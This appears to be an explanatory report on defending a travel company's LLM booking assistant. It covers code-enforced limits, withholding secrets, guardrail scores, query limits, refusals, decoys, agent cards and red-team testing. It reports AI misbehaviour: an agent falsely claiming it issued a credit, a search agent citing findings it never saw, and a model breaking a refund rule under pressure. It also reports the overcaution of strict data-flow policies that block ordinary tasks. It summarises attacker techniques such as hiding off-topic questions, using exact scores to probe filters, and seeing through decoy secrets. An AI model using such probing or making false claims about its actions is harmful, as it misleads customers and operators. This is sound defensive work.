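CaMeL is the best-known example of the fifth design, and its checks on where data came from can block a lot of legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of the 21 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo's Slack domain with its policies on. A comparable system, TypeGuard, went from completing 15 tasks to 8 when its developers enabled similar policies.

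In one of those Slack tasks, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague, Dora, whose email address is on her website. The agent has to take the address from a web page, which a strict policy treats as untrusted. A policy that blocks an attacker's address may therefore block Dora's too.

Blocking the last few attacks can make an agent much less useful. *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that makes its plan before it reads untrusted data. Attacks on it succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Adding rules about data flow reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%.

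More selective rules block less of an agent's work. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under a policy that blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content, and 62.5% under a policy based on where the data for each action had come from.

Rules based on the company's own records can even make an agent more useful. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a shop assistant whose system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a PayPal refund and threatened to complain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it. When the researchers added code that checked the requested payment method against the order record, the assistant refused and passed the case to an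 employee.

They tested similar checks on other rules for shops and airlines. When a tool call breaks a rule, the software blocks it and the model tries again. With the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 77.4%, and completed 75.2% of tasks correctly, up from 71.8%. GPT-5 improved similarly. The checks didn't hinder legitimate work because the company already held the facts they needed. CaMeL often has to block an action because it can't determine whether a stranger's data is safe to use.

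The 100% shows only that the assistant followed the rules as the researchers coded them. The printed version of the refund rule checks that the money is going to a gift card, but not that the card already belongs to the customer, so another part of the system must check ownership.

### The refund limit and the off-topic rule

The £200 limit, like the bank's limit on transfers, should be enforced in code. The payments service only has to compare two numbers, and it never reads the conversation. Training the model to keep to the limit would be clumsy, because the company would have to retrain it whenever the figure changed.

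The payments service can enforce the refund limit because the assistant has to request a payment to break it. No equivalent service enforces the off-topic rule, which the assistant can break just by writing a reply. To enforce that rule, software would have to decide whether the reply is about travel. A customer might ask which vaccinations she needs for Kenya, how to request a gluten-free meal in Japanese, or whether the assistant can write a short poem for her to read at a beach wedding the company arranged. Even the company's employees might disagree about whether the poem is on topic.

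The same words can be on topic in one conversation and off topic in another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a reasonable reply if the user asked how often to file a tax report, but not if they asked how often to shower. Their guide model does not take the question as input, so it would treat both replies alike.

The company could use another model to check whether each message is on topic. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who call staying on topic the largest problem for a customer service chatbot, point out that a classifier usually makes one decision about a whole message. An attacker can get an unrelated question through by putting it in the same message as a travel question. Training on varied examples would probably help, but like an instruction, it only makes off-topic replies less likely.

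Code could enforce the rule completely if the company gave up free conversation. An assistant that could only choose from prewritten replies would never write a computer program, but it also couldn't answer the question about Kenya unless someone had written an answer in advance. A less drastic option is to limit the harm without judging the topic, for example by capping the length of replies and the number of messages per customer. These caps would make the assistant much less attractive as a source of free computing like Chipotle's assistant.

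Even with a refund limit in code, the company can't fully control what the assistant promises. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a user asks a support agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the agent's tools can issue a credit, but the agent can still write that it has done so. Similarly, the booking assistant could promise a £500 refund that the payments service would then refuse to pay, and the company would have to dispute the promise with a customer who has a screenshot of it. The company could reduce this risk by removing the customer's message before the model writes its final reply, so that the arguments in the message can't affect what the model promises.

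Secrecy could still make attacks harder where the company can't enforce a rule in code. It does little to prevent off-topic use, because an attacker who wants to disguise an unrelated question mainly needs to know that the assistant deals with travel.

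## What an operator can withhold, item by item, and what it costs users

The travel company has four options for each piece of information about its booking assistant. It can delete the information, store it where the model can't read it, let the model read it but hide it from the public, or publish it. The choice depends mostly on who needs the information. If the model can do its job without it, the company should keep it out of the model's input so that the model can't leak it. If honest customers need it, the company should publish it and build the assistant so that publishing does little harm. The company can consider secrecy for the remaining information, which the model needs but honest customers don't.

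| Information | What to do | Reason | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as the key to the payments service | Keep out of the model's input | The model never needs to read them | An attacker can still get the assistant to use the service |
| Transaction thresholds, such as the £200 refund limit | Publish, and enforce in code | Customers need the figure, and knowing it doesn't help anyone exceed it | False claims below £200 |
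| Customer data | Keep out of the model's input, except the logged-in customer's own bookings | The model can't show one customer another's records | Planted text can misuse the current customer's data |
| Tool descriptions | Remove tools the assistant doesn't need, publish what it can do, and withhold the technical details | Customers need to know that it can give refunds, but not how it words the request | Users may get the assistant to describe its tools |
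| The model's name | Name the developer, but withhold the version | Customers may ask who receives their messages, while the version mainly helps attackers practise | Attackers can guess, or practise on several versions |
| The guardrail's supplier | Withhold | Customers have no use for it, and an attacker could practise on the same product | The assistant's responses may give it away |
| Safety scores | Remove from everything the customer's device receives | A score shows an attacker whether he is getting closer | He still sees whether his message got through |
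| Error messages | Publish what the customer can act on, and remove the rest | Customers need to correct mistakes | Each correction reveals part of a rule |
| The statement of purpose | Publish | Customers need it, and the website reveals it anyway | Attackers can disguise requests as travel questions |

The operator should keep the thresholds for fraud checks private, unlike the refund limit, because a customer who knows that his third illness claim in one summer will go to an employee can stop at two.

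The model's name is the least clear case, because hiding it probably does little for a company that already uses a strong model.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's input and output

The company can keep the payments key away from the model by storing it in a back-end service, ordinary software that sits between the model and the payments system. The model's request contains only a booking reference and an amount. The service checks the customer's login, adds the key and passes the request on. MITRE recommends least privilege for agents too, and says shared tools should apply the restrictions of the agent calling them. Under that rule, the search tool would open only the logged-in customer's bookings.

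Operators can also withhold less obvious details, such as the type of database behind a tool. OWASP warns that if the system prompt names it, an attacker could use that to choose an SQL injection attack. The model can look up a booking without this detail.

Software around the model can leak information too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in Open WebUI, a program that organisations use to run their own chat assistants. When an ordinary user logged in, the browser requested a list of available models, and the server sent the administrator's system prompts along with it. The user didn't have to ask the model anything, so the leak would have happened even if the model never revealed its instructions. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.8.9. The entry's advice is to send ordinary users only the model's name and other non-sensitive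 details.

The travel company's server could build every response from a short list of permitted fields, such as the reply and the booking reference. This is safer than deleting forbidden fields, because a developer who later adds a debugging field may forget to add it to the forbidden list. A permitted list would also withhold the tool calls and classifier output that Quarkslab's testers obtained from a support assistant, provided the server sent them as separate fields. The model could still mention the same information in its reply.

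### Scores, query limits and probing

A guardrail often gives each message a score, such as 0.93 for a probable attack, and blocks any message above a threshold. MITRE's catalogue includes a measure called *Predictive AI Output Obfuscation* for systems that assign labels or scores, so it applies to the travel company's filter but not to the chatbot itself. MITRE advises returning only what the application needs, which may mean rounding the scores or leaving them out.

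An invented example shows why withholding exact scores helps. Suppose a message has ten parts, each with two possible wordings, and each wording raises or lowers the filter's score independently. Only one combination scores below the blocking threshold. An attacker who sees exact scores can measure the effect of each part separately and work out the right combination after 11 attempts. An attacker who sees only whether the message was blocked may have to try all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Real filters usually let more than one combination through, so the difference would be smaller.

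Users lose nothing when the operator hides the guardrail's scores. But an attacker can still learn from which messages get through, and researchers have trained imitations of guardrails using only a system's answers.

Query limits slow this kind of learning. MITRE recommends setting them for each user, device or other verified identity, with short-term caps on speed and longer-term quotas. In Swept AI's tests, screening of incoming messages failed after about 390 requests. If the travel company allowed 50 messages a day, an attacker would need eight days to send that many from one account, or one day from eight accounts. MITRE therefore advises watching for people who spread requests across accounts or use stolen logins. The company could require a login for refunds but not for general questions, so people comparing holidays don't have to open an account.

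A limit on messages won't stop a customer who needs only one plausible lie to get a refund. MITRE also recommends limiting an agent's tool calls and the spending it can trigger. A monthly cap on the refunds the assistant can give each customer would at least stop him from getting one every week with the same lie.

The company also needs to look for systematic probing, such as a customer who asks for £150, £180, £195 and £205 with a different story each time. MITRE recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps and tool use as well as its replies, which would show the requests the payments service rejected. Publishing the £200 limit makes probing easier to spot, because honest customers no longer have a reason to test it. An attacker who works slowly through several accounts may still escape notice.

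### What a refusal tells customers and attackers

An operator can withhold the reason for a refusal, but that reason can help users. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a cancelled ferry that she booked with another company. If the assistant explains that it can refund only its own bookings, she knows where to go next. If it just says that it can't help, she may try several more times. The explanation also helps an attacker, because he learns which rule blocked his request and which part of his story to change.

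*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people dislike different refusals. It gave 480 people requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for classic jokes, and told them which motive to imagine. The participants then rated prepared answers. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Giving a reason or offering a related topic helped somewhat. The best-rated refusal was a partial answer that gave general information but no details anyone could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The imagined motive made very little difference overall.

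A partial answer would be risky for the booking assistant. Zheng and colleagues made these answers deliberately vague, with no indication that they were refusals. A customer who got one about her refund might wait for money that wasn't coming.

Explanations also help less when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 prepared answers, some true and some false, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most groups also saw two or four refusals. When there were two, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. So better wording probably can't make up for a filter that often blocks honest customers.

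People's satisfaction is an imperfect guide, however. The participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They also saw only generic reasons for refusals, such as that the system had found conflicting information, and could not rephrase their questions. Neither study measured how many additional honest users would get what they needed after a specific refusal, or how much such a refusal would help an attacker.

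A sensible compromise is for the assistant to be specific about published rules and vague about hidden checks. It can tell a customer that it can't refund more than £200 and that an employee must approve the rest. If a filter blocks a message, the assistant can say that it couldn't process the message, list what it can help with and offer to transfer the customer to an employee. It should use the same words when the model itself refuses a suspicious request, because SentinelOne's testers learned about a chatbot's limits from differences in its refusals. Even then, a noticeably faster reply may reveal a filter that acts before the model runs. The drawback is that honest customers whom the filter blocks by mistake won't know what to change.

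Error messages need similar care. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between AI agents, tells servers to explain which input was wrong and how to correct it. But servers should not distinguish between a record that doesn't exist and one that the caller isn't allowed to see. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls that difference "an enumeration oracle", meaning that an attacker could try many booking references to learn which are real. The booking assistant can say in both cases that it can't find the booking in the customer's account. An honest customer will still know to check for a typo. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says the server must check permission before running any query that could reveal whether a record exists.

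The wording of the payments service's refusals also matters, because the model reads them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests how AI agents react when a search tool refuses a question it can't answer. Two agents declined to answer 79.5% of the time on average after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never declined. In 72% of the cases where it then gave a wrong answer, its reasoning mentioned a finding it had never seen. So when the payments service rejects a refund, it could instruct the assistant to tell the customer that no payment will be made. That might reduce false promises, and the instruction contains nothing the operator needs to hide.

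### Decoys and false answers

An operator can also mislead attackers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a secret in a chatbot's system prompt and then tried to extract each other's secrets. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, and the organisers accepted 44 defences. All three winning defences put false secrets in the prompt, so attackers couldn't be sure that a secret they extracted was real. One team expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt, so it labelled a decoy as the first.

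Attackers still broke every defence at least once. Some noticed that they kept getting the same wrong secret, guessed that it was a decoy and got the model to ignore it. Debenedetti and colleagues report that teams often assumed, correctly, that their rivals would use defences like their own. Two of the three winning defence teams also won prizes for their attacks. Decoys may therefore work less well once attackers expect them. It is also unclear how much the decoys contributed, because the winning defences filtered the model's replies as well.

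Decoys can be more useful as alarms. *PHANTOM* (2026) covers honeytokens, which are fake credentials or records with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses one is almost certainly an intruder. Skilled attackers can recognise generic honeytokens, whose names don't match the organisation's naming habits, so a fake payments key would have to look like the travel company's real keys. Attackers might also suspect any key in a system prompt, since OWASP tells operators not to put keys there.

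In *Perry* (2025), an AI attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data from a network in two of ten trials without decoys. With each of three decoy strategies, it failed in all ten trials and wasted about 90% of its commands on the decoys. The wasted commands are better evidence that the decoys worked than the drop in thefts, because an attacker with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time by chance.

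Decoys have been slow to catch on even for ordinary passwords. In 2013, researchers proposed storing decoy passwords beside real ones, but no major login platform has adopted the idea, according to *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025). Das and Kundu argue that it still needs work on reliability and integration with existing systems.

Some newer defences use the assistant's replies to deceive attackers. *HoneyTrap* (2026) presents a system that answers ordinary questions normally but gives delayed, ambiguous or misleading answers to messages it classifies as malicious. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes sending harmless answers that look harmful, so that an automated attacker mistakes them for successful jailbreaks.

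Misleading answers are riskier for honest customers than a fake key they will never see. At AdvGuard's worst false alarm rate, 340 of every 10,000 honest messages would get a misleading answer. A customer who gets a refusal can phone the company, but one who gets the wrong departure time may miss her ferry. The travel company should therefore use decoys only where honest customers have no reason to look, and never in answers about travel or refunds.

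### Agents that advertise to other agents

People can find out what the booking assistant does by reading the website, but another company's AI agent needs a description that software can process, and may book elsewhere if it can't find one. The A2A protocol provides this description in an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists an agent's name, skills and login method, often with example requests. The card also gives attackers much of what they would otherwise have to discover themselves. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026.

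The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* warns that cards can reveal internal addresses and sensitive skills. The protocol therefore lets an agent have a second, extended card, which callers can read only after logging in. It can list more skills than the public card, and its contents can depend on the caller's level of access. The travel company's public card could offer trip searches and booking changes. Its extended card, for travel agents with a contract, could add group bookings and refunds on a client's behalf.

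The company would still have to check permission for every request. An attacker could learn about a hidden skill from a careless partner or by becoming a partner.

Companies use these options differently. According to Corti's *Agent cards*, callers must log in to read any of its cards. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes an extended card identical to the public one, so the public card leaves nothing out. IETF's *SD Agent*, a draft standard since replaced by a later draft, would let an agent reveal only some entries on its card while others could still verify its identity.

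Few companies publish agent cards so far. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts from his catalogue of online services. About 20,000 responded, and only 65 providers had a card. One card listed 25 skills. Only ten cards passed all his format checks, so other agents may not be able to read many of the rest.

The booking assistant may also have to read other companies' cards, and Ghumare warns that a card's text can carry a prompt injection into the model that reads it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a card since its owner signed it, but the owner may still be untrustworthy.

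### Testing the choices with two teams

The company can test its choices with two red teams, groups that attack a system with the owner's permission. One team gets the documentation, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the guardrail's settings and the criteria for reviewing refunds. The other gets only what a customer could find. MITRE advises defining an attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and deciding in advance what counts as success and when to stop. The teams should differ only in knowledge, so both need the same kind of account, the same number of attempts and the same goals, such as getting an undeserved refund and reading another customer's booking.

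If both teams succeed, secrecy wasn't protecting the company, and it has to fix the weakness. If only the informed team succeeds, the company should find out which document helped, then fix the weakness or, if it can't, keep that document private. If both teams fail, the company has some reason to think that publishing would be safe, though the teams may just have been weak. If only the uninformed team succeeds, it may have been more skilled or luckier, but the company still has a weakness to fix.

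With only two teams, a difference in skill could easily look like an effect of the documentation. The company can reduce this problem by giving each team the documentation for a different half of the goals. It could also give the uninformed team one document at a time after its first attempts, to see which one leads to a new attack, though some of the improvement would come from practice.

The travel company should also test how the assistant answers honest customers. The competition's organisers accepted only 44 of the 72 defences that teams submitted, after checking that the chatbots still answered questions unrelated to the secret. The company needs to test questions close to what it is hiding as well, such as genuine refund claims, because vague answers do the most damage there.

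Suppose specific refusals let attackers succeed in two more of every 50 attempts, while vague refusals leave 12 more of every 50 honest customers without a refund they are owed. In a month with 1,000 honest claims initially refused and ten fraud attempts, specific refusals would cost the company an expected £80 at most, while vague refusals would leave 240 more customers without their money.
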